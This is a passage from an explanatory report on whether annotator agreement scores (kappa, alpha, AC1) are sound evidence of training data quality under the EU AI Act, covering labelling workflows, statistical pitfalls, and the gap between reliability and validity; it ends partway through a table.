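# Annotator agreement as regulatory evidence of training data quality

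## How data is labelled and why agreement is offered as proof of quality

Annotator agreement is the extent to which people who independently label the same data give it the same labels. Many AI systems learn from labelled examples, such as scans that a radiologist has marked for tumours or posts that readers have marked as offensive or harmless. Developers often have more than one person label the same items and then compute an agreement score. The score may be the plain percentage of matching labels or a statistic such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for matches that would occur by chance. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) traces the method to content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, and its adoption in language technology to a 1996 paper by Jean Carletta.

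The people who run the labelling and the readers of their papers have been the main users of agreement scores, but regulators may now see them too. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets quality requirements for the data behind high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, that face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. These requirements apply to the provider, which is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A provider that has to show an authority that its labels are sound may offer an agreement score, because it often already has one. Whether a high score is good evidence that the data is correct, unbiased and fit for purpose depends in part on how raw items are labelled.

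### From post to label

Suppose a company wants a filter for offensive posts and has 10,000 posts to train it on. (The Act does not list such a filter as a high-risk use, but labelling data for a tool that screens job applicants involves the same steps.) The team first writes guidelines that define "offensive", perhaps "mark a post offensive if it insults a person or a group", with examples and rules for awkward cases such as quoted insults and jokes between friends. It then recruits annotators, which are people or models that assign labels to data items. A label is the category, score or preference that an annotator records for an item, and the panel is the group of annotators who labelled the dataset.

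Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, divide the work into task design, annotator management and label collection, quality assessment, and finally improvement and adjudication. In practice, a careful team repeats these stages several times. Klie and colleagues recommend running a pilot study and then labelling in batches, checking each batch and revising the guidelines if there are problems. In the pilot for the offensive-post filter, annotators might disagree about sarcasm. The team adds a rule that sarcastic insults count as offensive, and in the next batch the annotators agree, though they would presumably have agreed just as well under the opposite rule.

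Once the guidelines have settled, each post goes to three annotators who cannot see one another's labels. Four invented posts might come back like this:

| Post | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You people ruin every thread" | offensive | offensive | offensive | offensive |
| "Lovely goal, you absolute idiot" | offensive | offensive | not offensive | offensive |
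| "Another genius behind the wheel" | not offensive | offensive | not offensive | not offensive |
| "Train delayed again" | not offensive | not offensive | not offensive | not offensive |

The last column shows the result of adjudication, the step that settles on one label per item. The team used a majority vote, which is the most common form of aggregation (combining several annotators' labels into one). An expert could instead decide the label for each post, or a statistical model could weight each annotator's labels by that annotator's estimated pattern of errors. Among the labelled text datasets that Klie and colleagues examined, 34% used majority voting, 14% used manual curation and about 1% used a statistical model. For 46%, the published description was unclear or missing. Several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed thought that some of their items were truly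 ambiguous, but they aggregated the labels anyway because the next task needed a single label for each item.

A team computes the agreement score from the table's three middle columns, but the filter usually learns from the last one. In that column, the unanimous verdict on the first post looks the same as the split verdict on the second. If an expert overrules the panel on some posts, the score still reflects the labels from before the correction.

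To check individual annotators, the team may slip in posts that already have a reference label, which is treated as correct and often called a gold standard. Reference labels usually come from experts. Harvey and colleagues note that when no expert is available, teams often use the aggregated label instead, call it a "silver label", and treat agreement as a stand-in for truth. Checking annotators against silver labels therefore largely measures agreement a second time.

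The rest of this report refers to three properties of the finished labels. Reliability is how closely the labels would match if the labelling were repeated. Validity is how well the labels capture what the team set out to measure. Label bias is label error that differs systematically between groups of people or kinds of item. For example, a panel might mark harmless posts as offensive more often when they are written in one dialect than in another.

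### The argument in four premises

A provider that offers a high agreement score as proof that its data meets the legal standard relies, whether or not it says so, on a chain of four premises:

1. A high agreement score shows that the labelling is repeatable. (Tested in "What an agreement score computes and what moves it".)
2. Repeatable labels are correct. (Tested in "Why repeatable labels need not be correct" and "Cases in which annotators agreed and the labels misled".)
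3. Correct labels are unbiased. (Tested in "Cases in which annotators agreed and the labels misled" and "When disagreement is not error".)
4. Data with such labels is fit for purpose in the law's sense. (Tested in "What the EU AI Act requires of labelled data" and "How standards and official guidance could misread agreement".)

The conclusion that labels are repeatable is closest to what the agreement score measures, though even this extrapolates from one panel on one occasion to other panels on other occasions. Concluding that the labels are correct is a much larger step, because it moves from reliability to validity. Klie and colleagues, following the older literature on content analysis, treat reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient.

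Labels that are mostly correct can still be biased, because the errors can fall unevenly across groups. Entirely correct labels would avoid this problem, but no large dataset has them. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts (5%) are wrongly labelled, and 1,000 of the posts are in a minority dialect. If 400 of the errors fall on those posts, the error rate is 40% for writers of that dialect and about 1% for everybody else. The overall rate of 5% is accurate but doesn't show this difference.

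Finally, whether data is fit for purpose depends on more than its labels. Article 10 of the Act, which AESIA's *Data and data governance guideline* (2025) reprints for companies in Spain, requires data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, among other things. Even if every label were correct, English posts from ten years ago would be a poor basis for a filter meant for Polish teenagers.

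### Who offers the score as evidence, and for what

Some of the plainest advice to keep agreement scores for auditors comes from firms that sell labelling or labelling software, and so may benefit if it is followed. *EU AI Act High-Risk Requirements*, a guide from Kili Technology, whose labelling platform reports consensus scores, lists agreement metrics among the records that providers of high-risk systems "will need", along with guidelines, annotators' qualifications and quality assurance records. It adds that labelling partners must be ready to supply them. In *How to Build an AI Data Program That Survives a Compliance Audit*, Hinkkanen (2025), the head of the data work supplier Fuzu, tells firms to expect auditors to ask how they tracked agreement and below what threshold they sent data for review. Hinkkanen cites Article 17 of the Act for this, although the data requirements are in Article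 10. The advice itself is more careful than the citation, since it says that an average score is not enough and that firms should also keep the rate of disagreement for each item.

*Your AI Model Is Only As Compliant As The Data Behind It*, from the annotation firm auticon, warns that a company that never measured agreement is "exposed on bias and on explainability at the same time", because nobody can reconstruct the record afterwards. This is only partly true, since a company that kept each annotator's raw labels can compute the score years later, and one that did not can have a new panel relabel a sample. The larger problem is the claim about bias. A missing score may well embarrass a provider, but a recorded one would answer a charge of bias only if repeatable labels were also correct and correct labels were also unbiased.

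Humans in the Loop, a social enterprise that also sells annotation, is the most careful of these firms about the law, though not entirely consistent. Its guide to Article 10 includes measuring agreement in one of four "non-negotiable elements" of a compliant workflow, but also says that Article 10 prescribes no agreement metric and that nobody should present one as a legal requirement. The firm advises measuring agreement where the task suits it, and keeping the results, before the obligations begin to apply in December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

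So the usual claim is that a provider should record the score, and none of these firms claims that a high score is enough. Claru's *Inter-Annotator Agreement*, from a data supplier, has the strongest wording. It calls agreement the "foundational quality metric" for labelled datasets and the primary statistical tool for telling reliable labels from noise, because a model can only be as reliable as its labels are consistent. By that reasoning, consistency sets an upper limit on quality but doesn't show how close the labels come to it. Some of the advice uses the score to diagnose problems, which is useful and doesn't depend on the four-premise argument. Kili Technology, for example, elsewhere recommends a pilot on 100 to 200 items and treats low agreement on a category as a sign that the guidelines for it are ambiguous.

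The evidence on how people use agreement scores in practice is less reassuring than the guides. Klie and colleagues collected 591 publications that introduced text datasets, nearly all from leading conferences and journals in language technology, and recorded how each had managed quality. People had labelled or written the data in 298 of them. Of these, 52% reported an agreement score, mostly to demonstrate the quality of the finished dataset. Only 18% estimated an error rate by inspecting a sample of the finished labels, and 9% used control questions with known answers. About 65% reported some way of estimating quality. Subtracting the 18% and the 9% from that figure shows that at least 38% reported an agreement score with neither an error rate nor control questions. Some of these will have validated their labels in other ways, as 41% of all the publications did.

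The papers introducing these datasets seldom explained what their agreement scores meant. In 52% of cases they stated the value without comment. In 27% they described it in their own words, as "high" or "fair" or "substantial", and some called values below 0.3 reasonable. In only 5% did they compare it with earlier studies of similar tasks. Klie and colleagues found no publication that gave a confidence interval for its score. Where agreement was computed on only part of the data, the median size of that part was 200 items, while Klie and colleagues recommend roughly 500. They rated overall quality management as subpar in about 30% of publications, a grade they gave to papers that reported no agreement score, validation, inspection or other measure.

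These figures cover only what researchers chose to report, and they largely leave out industrial datasets, which will matter more to a regulator. One author, Klie, did all the coding, so the survey relied on repeated rounds of checking instead of an agreement score. The sample leans towards popular datasets from selective venues, and Klie and colleagues expect that it makes the field look better than it is. The survey also does not show that an error rate can be trusted in place of an agreement score. TACRED is a dataset of relations between people and organisations. Its creators inspected 300 items and put the share of wrong labels at about 6.7%, but researchers who later inspected the whole dataset found 23.9%.

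### Why a regulator might like the number

Agreement appeals to anyone who must judge data from outside. It is a single figure, which an official can compare with a threshold or with the figure in last year's file. It costs little because it is calculated from labels the provider has already paid for, whereas measuring an error rate means paying someone competent to recheck several hundred items. It also doesn't require known correct answers. As Harvey and colleagues point out, a team can calculate agreement for any labelling task in which several annotators have labelled each item, and if the right answers were available for every item, there would be no need to label. This is a considerable advantage for a label such as "offensive", which has no register of correct answers.

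Regulatory practice also encourages the use of agreement as proof of quality. Assessing compliance largely means reading documents. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), for example, tests how well language models judge regulatory compliance by giving them excerpts of technical documentation. A number is easier to put in a document than a discussion of what "offensive" ought to mean. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has published a catalogue that turns the Act's abstract terms for data quality into concrete measures and metrics, according to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025).

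One regulator, the French data protection authority (CNIL), already names agreement in its guidance. *Annotating data* (2026), which CNIL wrote under data protection law and not under the AI Act, treats agreement as one of several checks. It suggests evaluating agreement in an early validation phase when several people do the annotation, along with closely analysing a random sample of labels. It also recommends continuing checks such as audits, further samples and user feedback.

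Academic publishing gives some idea of what happens when outsiders expect an agreement figure. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers, all based in North America, which is too few to represent the profession. Most of those who managed annotation tried to reach high agreement, and felt they often needed it for third parties to accept their labels as valid. Several also said that high agreement does not imply correctness. One interviewee had worked on trial transcripts, marking passages that stereotyped women. The team chose to label longer stretches of text to raise agreement, knowing that a remark repeated three times in one exchange would then count only once, and that repetition was part of what made such remarks harmful.

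## What an agreement score computes and what moves it

The team with the trial transcripts raised its agreement score by choosing longer passages, although its annotators may not have read any more accurately than before. Such choices matter for the provider's first premise, that a high score shows the labelling is repeatable. How much they matter depends on how the team calculates the score.

### Four ways to calculate agreement

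The simplest score is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Its weakness is that people who guess also agree some of the time, and how often depends on the task. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) points out that two people who choose at random between two equally likely categories will agree on half of the items, but only on a third with three categories. Guessing produces even more agreement when one category is common. Two annotators who each label a random 95% of posts harmless will agree on 90.5% of them.

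Most other scores therefore include a chance correction. They start from the observed agreement, Aₒ, and subtract Aₑ, the agreement expected if the annotators had labelled at random at their own rates. They then divide by the most agreement beyond chance that anyone could have reached:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Agreement scores differ in how they estimate chance agreement and in the data they suit.

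| Score | Formula | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | matching items ÷ all items | Two annotators, with no chance correction |
| Cohen's kappa | κ as above, with Aₑ = Σ p₁(k) × p₂(k) | Two annotators who both label every item, with unordered categories |
| Fleiss' kappa | κ as above, with Aₑ = Σ p(k)² | Three or more annotators, unordered categories, and the same number of labels for every item |
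| Krippendorff's alpha | α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ | Any number of annotators, gaps in the data, and ordered or numerical labels |

Here p₁(k) and p₂(k) are the shares of items that the first and second annotators put in category k, and p(k) is that category's share of all labels. Σ sums the products over all categories. Dₒ and Dₑ are observed and expected disagreement.

Three annotators labeled each of the four invented posts in the previous section, which gives three pairs of annotators per post. All three pairs agree on each of the two unanimous posts, and one pair in three agrees on each of the two split posts, so the observed agreement averages 0.67. Half of the twelve labels are "offensive", so the expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Fleiss' kappa is then (0.67 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.33. For alpha, the observed disagreement is 1/3 and the expected disagreement, corrected for the small number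 of labels, is 6/11, so alpha is 1 − (1/3) / (6/11), or 0.39. The gap between the two scores shrinks as the dataset grows.

Alpha also lets a team decide how serious each disagreement is, so that a 4 against a 5 on a rating scale counts for less than a 1 against a 5. This freedom makes values hard to compare. In one study, Artstein and Poesio asked people to mark the stretch of dialogue to which a word such as "that" referred. Alpha for the same data ranged from 0.12 to almost 1, depending on how they measured the distance between two answers.

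The name "kappa" refers to more than one statistic. Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, an older statistic, and not Cohen's kappa. Cohen's formula uses each annotator's own label rates, whereas Fleiss' formula pools them. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled kind, which includes alpha, for claims that labelling is repeatable, because such claims concern annotators in general and not only the two who did the work. In practice, the two kinds usually give similar scores.

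### Why 90% agreement can mean a kappa of 0.80 or 0.11

The difference is much larger when one category is rare. Suppose two annotators label two sets of 1,000 posts as offensive ("yes") or not ("no") and agree on 900 posts in each set.

| | Balanced set | Rare-yes set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 450 | 10 |
| Both say no | 450 | 890 |
| Only annotator 1 says yes | 50 | 50 |
| Only annotator 2 says yes | 50 | 50 |
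| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.887 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the balanced set, each annotator says yes to half of the posts, so chance alone would give an agreement of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80. In the rare-yes set, each annotator says yes to only 60 posts. Chance agreement is then 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887, close to the observed 0.9, and kappa falls to 0.11. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this prevalence effect in 1990, and many researchers call it the kappa paradox.

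Artstein and Poesio argue that the low value is justified. Labels are reliable only if annotators can tell the categories apart, and two people who said no to nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. They show that when yes is rare, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's yes posts that the other also marked yes. In the rare-yes set that share is 10 out of 60, or 17%. For a filter meant to catch the rare posts, that share matters more than the 90%. They also accept that annotators can be right about most items in such data and still get a low kappa, so a low value alone does not prove the labels are bad.

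A real example is *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), a dataset of 50 news articles labelled for wording that exploits readers' cognitive biases. One of its categories is the bandwagon effect, in which people give a claim more weight because it is popular. Two trained annotators agreed on whether this effect was present in 45 of the 50 articles, yet kappa was 0.23. One annotator found the effect in three articles and the other in four. Since they disagreed on five articles, they both found it in only one, and their other 44 agreements were that it was absent. A third annotator, who settled the final labels, found the effect in seven articles, including at least one that neither of the first two had marked.

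If one annotator gives every item the same label, kappa is zero however often the other annotator agrees, because the observed and expected agreement are equal. This happened in some of the samples in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for a rating on which two annotators agreed about 13 of 14 models. It also reports 0.00 for a rating on which they agreed about all 14, which cannot be right, because with perfect agreement the formula gives 1, or zero divided by zero if the annotators used only one score. Kappa can also be negative when agreement is high. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), annotators gave exactly the same score for the form of legal summaries 78.6% of the time, and kappa was −0.11.

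Gwet's *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) proposed a different coefficient, AC1, to avoid such results. With two categories, its expected agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of yes labels. AC1 and kappa are both 0.80 in the balanced set, but in the rare-yes set AC1 is 0.89 and kappa is 0.11, so the same labelling can look excellent or very poor depending on the coefficient. The annotators in *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) agreed on 95% of labels on average, but kappa indicated only moderate agreement. The paper treats AC1, at 0.945, as the more meaningful figure and calls the agreement nearly perfect. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* also uses an alternative to the usual kappa to argue that peer review is more reliable than most people think.

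Statisticians disagree about which coefficient is right. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes Gwet's objection that kappa's estimate of chance treats every label as if the annotator had assigned it at random, and the reply from Kraemer and colleagues that no measure easily shows high reliability when the items are nearly all alike. The reply seems stronger when the rare category is the one that matters. In the rare-yes set, the annotators agreed on only 10 of the 110 posts that either of them marked yes, which readers could not tell from an AC1 of 0.89. A provider could also calculate both coefficients and report the higher one. Publishing the counts would prevent this, since anyone could then calculate every coefficient.

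### Where the cut-offs come from

Readers usually judge a score by one of two sets of cut-offs. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, called a kappa below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They introduced these names to keep their terms consistent when discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from patient records. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them only as useful benchmarks for that example. Their paper does not show that labels with a "substantial" kappa are good enough for any particular use.

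The other cut-offs, 0.667 and 0.80, come from Klaus Krippendorff's work on content analysis. They reached language technology through Carletta's 1996 paper, *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*. According to Artstein and Poesio, Carletta reported that content analysts regarded values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Many researchers then treated 0.8 as the target and 0.67 as the fallback. Krippendorff's 1980 description of the 0.67 boundary had been "highly tentative and cautious", and by 2004 Krippendorff was calling even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

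A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low by Krippendorff's standard for even a tentative conclusion. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text that prints Landis and Koch's scale beside a slightly different one, says it is hard to decide how large kappa should be, because that depends on what the assessment is for. Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that only values above 0.8 ensured reasonable quality, but they doubt that one cut-off suits every purpose.

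Artstein and Poesio describe a further difficulty for training data, based on simulations that Reidsma and Carletta published in 2008. The simulated models could learn well from very noisy labels if the disagreements followed no pattern, but had trouble with highly reproducible labels if the remaining disagreements did follow one. A cut-off cannot separate these cases, because an agreement score counts disagreements whether or not they form a pattern that a model could learn.

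### Why a single value is not enough

Comparing a score with a cut-off also treats the score as exact, but it is an estimate from a sample of items. A confidence interval shows how far the estimate might be from the value a much larger sample would give. For the balanced set of 1,000 posts, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.84 around the kappa of 0.80. The median sample in the survey by Klie and colleagues was 200 items. With 200 posts in the same proportions, the interval would be 0.72 to 0.88. A provider that reported 0.80 from such a sample could not tell whether its labelling was above or below Krippendorff's cut-off.

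The uncertainty is much larger for rare categories. For the bandwagon effect in BAIT, the same formula gives an interval of about −0.2 to 0.7, and even that is only a rough guide with so few positive articles. Changing one label would have moved kappa from 0.23 to −0.06 if one annotator had missed the only article both marked, or to 0.46 if one annotator had marked one more of the articles the other marked. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff recommends using a sample in which every category is common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. At the rates in BAIT, that would take about 1,000 articles.

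Landis and Koch published the variances of their kappas, so readers can calculate confidence intervals. For the 69 patients from New Orleans, kappa was 0.297, which is "fair" on their scale. The 95% interval runs from 0.14 ("slight") to 0.45 ("moderate"). A test showing that agreement is significantly better than chance can't replace the interval, because labels can be better than guesses and still be too unreliable to use.

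These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of items but not from the choice of annotators. If two people labelled 10,000 posts, the interval could be narrow, but a regulator would learn little from it about whether two other people would give the same labels.

### How a score can rise while the labels get no better

A team whose agreement score is too low can have its annotators label more carefully, but it can also raise the score in several other ways that don't necessarily make any label more accurate.

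A team might, for example, drop the items on which annotators disagree. If it deletes 50 of the 100 disputed posts from the balanced set, 25 of each kind, kappa rises from 0.80 to 0.89 even though none of the remaining labels has changed. Harvey and colleagues list this kind of filtering among the usual decisions in an annotation project, along with choosing a metric and a threshold for it. Teams can also drop whole categories. During the calibration rounds for BAIT, Fettach and De Bie removed several candidate biases that annotators could not reliably recognise, so their average kappa of 0.53 covers only the nine categories that remained. They disclose this, and the choice is reasonable for a benchmark, but a deployed system will still encounter the kinds of item that its developers found too hard to label.

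Merging categories has a similar effect. The neurologists in Landis and Koch's example classified patients as having certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. When Landis and Koch merged certain with probable and possible with doubtful, kappa rose from 0.208 to 0.408 for the 149 Winnipeg patients and from 0.297 to 0.386 for the New Orleans patients, although neither neurologist had looked at any record again. Landis and Koch did this to find out where the diagnostic criteria were unclear, which is a good use of the method, but a provider could do the same to reach a target. Artstein and Poesio report a larger rise from Jean Véronis's work on the meanings of French nouns, where merging dictionary senses raised kappa from about 0.45 to 0.86. They caution that merging categories afterwards is not equivalent to running a new study with fewer categories.

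A third way to raise the score is to remove annotators who dissent. Suppose annotators A and B have a kappa of 0.80 with each other, and each has a kappa of 0.50 with C. The average over the three pairs is 0.60, and without C it is 0.80. With two categories and a majority vote, removing C doesn't change the final label on any item where A and B agree, because their two votes already decided it. Where A and B disagree, the team no longer has a third vote to break the tie. Harvey and colleagues describe research by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on managers who often treated low agreement as error and refused to accept, or pay for, the work of many annotators. Widespread disagreement is more likely to come from ambiguous instructions or from items that contain too little information, and removing annotators fixes neither problem.

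The choice of annotators can influence how much they agree. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders and found less disagreement between reviewers of similar gender, although most of the study's effects were small. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators with stock analysts. Two like-minded analysts will agree more often than an optimist and a pessimist, but advice on which the optimist and pessimist agree deserves more confidence. Annotators who rely on the same language model also become more like-minded, as "Cases in which annotators agreed and the labels misled" describes.

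Teams can also narrow the guidelines until there is less to disagree about. Artstein and Poesio give an example from dialogue labelling, where one utterance often does two things, such as stating a fact and acknowledging a question. When annotators could mark each function separately, kappa for some functions was as low as 0.15. Results like this led many researchers back to schemes in which annotators had to pick one function. A well-known scheme of this type reached 0.80, but its labels could no longer show that an utterance was both a statement and an acknowledgement.

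Annotators often have no say in how the categories they apply are defined. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang described in 2020 how the clients of annotation companies impose their own categories on annotators. Annotators who would define a category differently are then likely to label as instructed, so a high agreement score may mainly reflect that they followed the client's definition.

Finally, annotators can confer before the team computes the score. If the two annotators of the rare-yes set met and settled their 100 disagreements by tossing a coin, kappa would rise from 0.11 to 1. Krippendorff's conditions for measuring repeatability, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, require at least three annotators, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. Fettach and De Bie calculated agreement before anyone resolved the disagreements, and so did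 *Move Fast and Mend Things*, but both used only two annotators. Real discussions are better than coin tosses, but they may not help as much as the new score suggests. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies of grant panels in which discussion reduced the disagreement between reviewers without making the final score more reliable overall.

### When a higher score does mean better labels

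Several of these practices can also improve the labels. This is clearest for guidelines. If annotators disagree about quoted insults because nobody told them how to label them, a sensible rule will make the labels both more consistent and more accurate. Merging two categories does no harm if the system never needs to tell them apart, and removing an annotator who clicked at random improves the data.

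Some evidence also favors having raters discuss their ratings. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers independently rated the strength of published studies, and alpha for their overall ratings was only 0.16. After discussion, the agreed rating equalled the lowest of the three original ratings in 21 of 27 cases and was one step higher in the other six. *PEACHPIE* interprets this as a strong sign that discussion uncovers problems reviewers miss when they work alone. That may well be right, since a reviewer who spots a flaw can point it out to the others. But the figures would look the same if the harshest reviewer usually won the argument, and the comparison includes no outside check that could show which explanation is correct.

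The score rises whether or not the labels improve, so a team needs other evidence to tell whether they did. After adding a rule to the guidelines, the team can ask a subject expert with no stake in the score whether the changed labels fit the concept better than the old ones. This would distinguish a good rule on sarcastic insults from the opposite rule, which agreement cannot do. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues checked the categories themselves in a similar way, by asking people who knew the underlying theory to rate how clear and practical each category was and how well it matched the theory.

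When a team removes an annotator, the reason matters. Someone who fails control questions with undisputed answers, or who labels the same items differently a few weeks later, is probably careless. An annotator who is consistent over time but differs from the majority may simply read the items differently (see "When disagreement is not error"). Few teams could currently make this distinction. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive for language technology, only 56 of which reported checking whether annotators agreed with their own earlier labels.

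A team that has dropped items or merged categories can publish the score for the original items and categories next to the new one. It can also give the final guidelines to a new panel, whose members work independently on a random sample that includes the kinds of item it dropped. If agreement between the new panel's labels and the old ones is close to the reported score, the labelling is repeatable under those guidelines. If agreement is much lower, the reported score probably came from the choice of people or items.

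## Why repeatable labels need not be correct

If the new panel's labels closely match the old ones, the provider has good support for its first premise, that the labelling is repeatable. People who use agreement scores sometimes assume the provider's second premise, that repeatable labels are correct, without arguing for it. For example, Craggs and Wood (2005) note that the coding manual for Switchboard DAMSL, a scheme for labelling telephone conversations, described kappa as a way to "assess labelling accuracy". But kappa compares annotators only with each other, so it could measure accuracy only with a further assumption about how annotators make mistakes.

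### Labelling as a form of measurement

Social scientists have thought about this problem for decades because they often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or social class. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2002) separates disputes about what a concept means from the question of whether a measurement captures it. Harvey and colleagues build on this work and treat labelling as measurement in four stages. A team defines its concept explicitly, turns the definition into an instrument, applies the instrument to each item, and checks whether the results are reliable and valid. For the offensive-post filter, the instrument is the guidelines and the labelling screen, and each label is one reading from it.

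In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) compare reliability to statistical precision, which means little scatter, and validity to the absence of statistical bias. In their first example, repeated measurements of a person's height with an accurate ruler scatter a little, but their average approaches the true height. For heights on dating profiles, they cite research by Toma and colleagues, who found that both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. Averaging many profiles would not remove this error, and anyone who assumed it was random would overestimate men's heights more than women's. The profiles might still be highly repeatable, since a man who adds three centimetres on one site may well add them on the next.

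Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. One is whether a measurement covers the whole concept, and another is whether it accidentally picks up something else, as a label for offensiveness might pick up dialect. Agreement between annotators doesn't establish either. A third aspect, convergent validity, is closer to agreement because it concerns whether a measurement correlates with other measurements of the same concept. But those other measurements must already have been shown to be valid. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending that use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Such scores would probably correlate with other scores that use arrests, which would create "a false sense of security". Agreement between two annotators who work from the same flawed guidelines can mislead in much the same way.

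A mistake that affects every annotator can enter at any stage before the final check. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) describes a definition that reduces a student's engagement to raising a hand. Annotators could agree closely on how many hands were raised and still miss every student who was quietly engaged. The way items are prepared can have a similar effect. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had crowdworkers judge how clear websites' terms of service were, and had to decide whether to strip out the formatting code. Stripping it made the pages easier to read but risked losing bold type, font sizes and colours. If a company had put a harsh clause in tiny grey print, annotators who saw only plain text would all have missed what made it unclear. Annotators with similar backgrounds may also misread an expression in the same way, even when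 they follow sound guidelines.

### Truth, shared error and individual error

With numerical ratings, simple algebra shows which of these mistakes affect an agreement score. Suppose two annotators rate how offensive a post is. Their ratings can be written as

X₁ = T + S + E₁

X₂ = T + S + E₂

where T is the true value for that post, S is the shared error, and E₁ and E₂ are the annotators' individual errors. Subtracting one rating from the other gives

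X₁ − X₂ = E₁ − E₂

Subtracting one annotator's rating from the other's removes both the true value and any error they share. If both annotators rate every post in one dialect two points too high, the difference between their ratings does not change.

A chance-corrected score such as alpha does respond to shared error, but in an unhelpful way. It compares the differences between annotators with the spread of the ratings across all posts, and that spread comes from T and S together. For a large dataset, the score is roughly

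variance of (T + S) ÷ [variance of (T + S) + variance of E]

so the calculation treats shared error as if it were real variation between posts. A shared error that makes posts look more different from one another than they are will raise the score.

Many researchers describe the same division as one between systematic and random error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models that judge text, assigns systematic error to validity and random error to reliability. This convention does not quite fit agreement scores, because an annotator who is always harsher than the rest of the panel makes a systematic error that still appears as disagreement. The error would be hidden only if the others were equally harsh.

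### The best case for agreement

A provider can reply that shared errors are rare. If annotators mostly make mistakes separately, high agreement is strong evidence of accuracy, and the evidence can be put into numbers. Suppose two annotators give yes-or-no labels, each is right with probability a, and a mistake by one has no bearing on whether the other makes a mistake on the same post. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is

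P = a² + (1 − a)²

If the two annotators agree on 96.08% of posts, their accuracy, a, must be either 0.98 or 0.02. Assuming they do better than a coin toss, it is 0.98. The team has estimated their accuracy without knowing the correct label of any post. The method works because independent mistakes seldom coincide. Two people who each err on 2% of posts would both err on only one post in 2,500.

The three annotators need not be equally accurate. If the first two are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂, their expected agreement is [1 + (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)] / 2, and the other two pairs follow the same formula. This gives three equations for the three unknown accuracies. For example, if the pairs agree on 86%, 77% and 74% of posts, the only solution in which every annotator does better than chance is accuracies of 95%, 90% and 80%.

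Dawid and Skene (1979) extended this kind of reasoning to any number of categories in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, and applied it to patient records. In outline, the method starts with a provisional label for each item, such as the majority vote, and compares each annotator's labels with these to estimate how often that annotator confuses one category with another. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, giving more weight to the annotators who seem more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. Such models are usually called latent class models because they infer a hidden (latent) class for each item.

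Some researchers prefer to estimate annotators' error rates with a probabilistic model rather than rely on agreement scores. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) compared the usual ways of evaluating trained annotators' labels for word meanings with a probabilistic model of crowdworkers' labels. They concluded that standard agreement measures are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high-quality dataset. A provider might therefore submit estimated error rates instead of an agreement score such as kappa, which would be better evidence. But the simple versions of these models assume that, among items with the same correct label, one annotator's errors are independent of another's.

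### What independence requires

Annotation teams also use the word "independent" for annotators who cannot see each other's labels. Working separately prevents copying, but the calculation is valid only if, when one annotator mislabels a post, the other is no more likely than usual to mislabel it too. Two annotators who have never heard an expression will probably both misunderstand it, even if they work in separate rooms.

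The formula for agreement can allow for this with one more term:

P = a² + (1 − a)² + 2c

Here c is the covariance of the two annotators' errors, which is the share of posts that both get wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. The labels give only P, but the formula has two unknowns, a and c. Agreement determines accuracy only if we assume independence, which sets c to zero. The error in the resulting accuracy estimate depends on how much the annotators' mistakes coincide. In each row below, each annotator is right on 98% of posts.

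| How the errors fall | Agreement | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|
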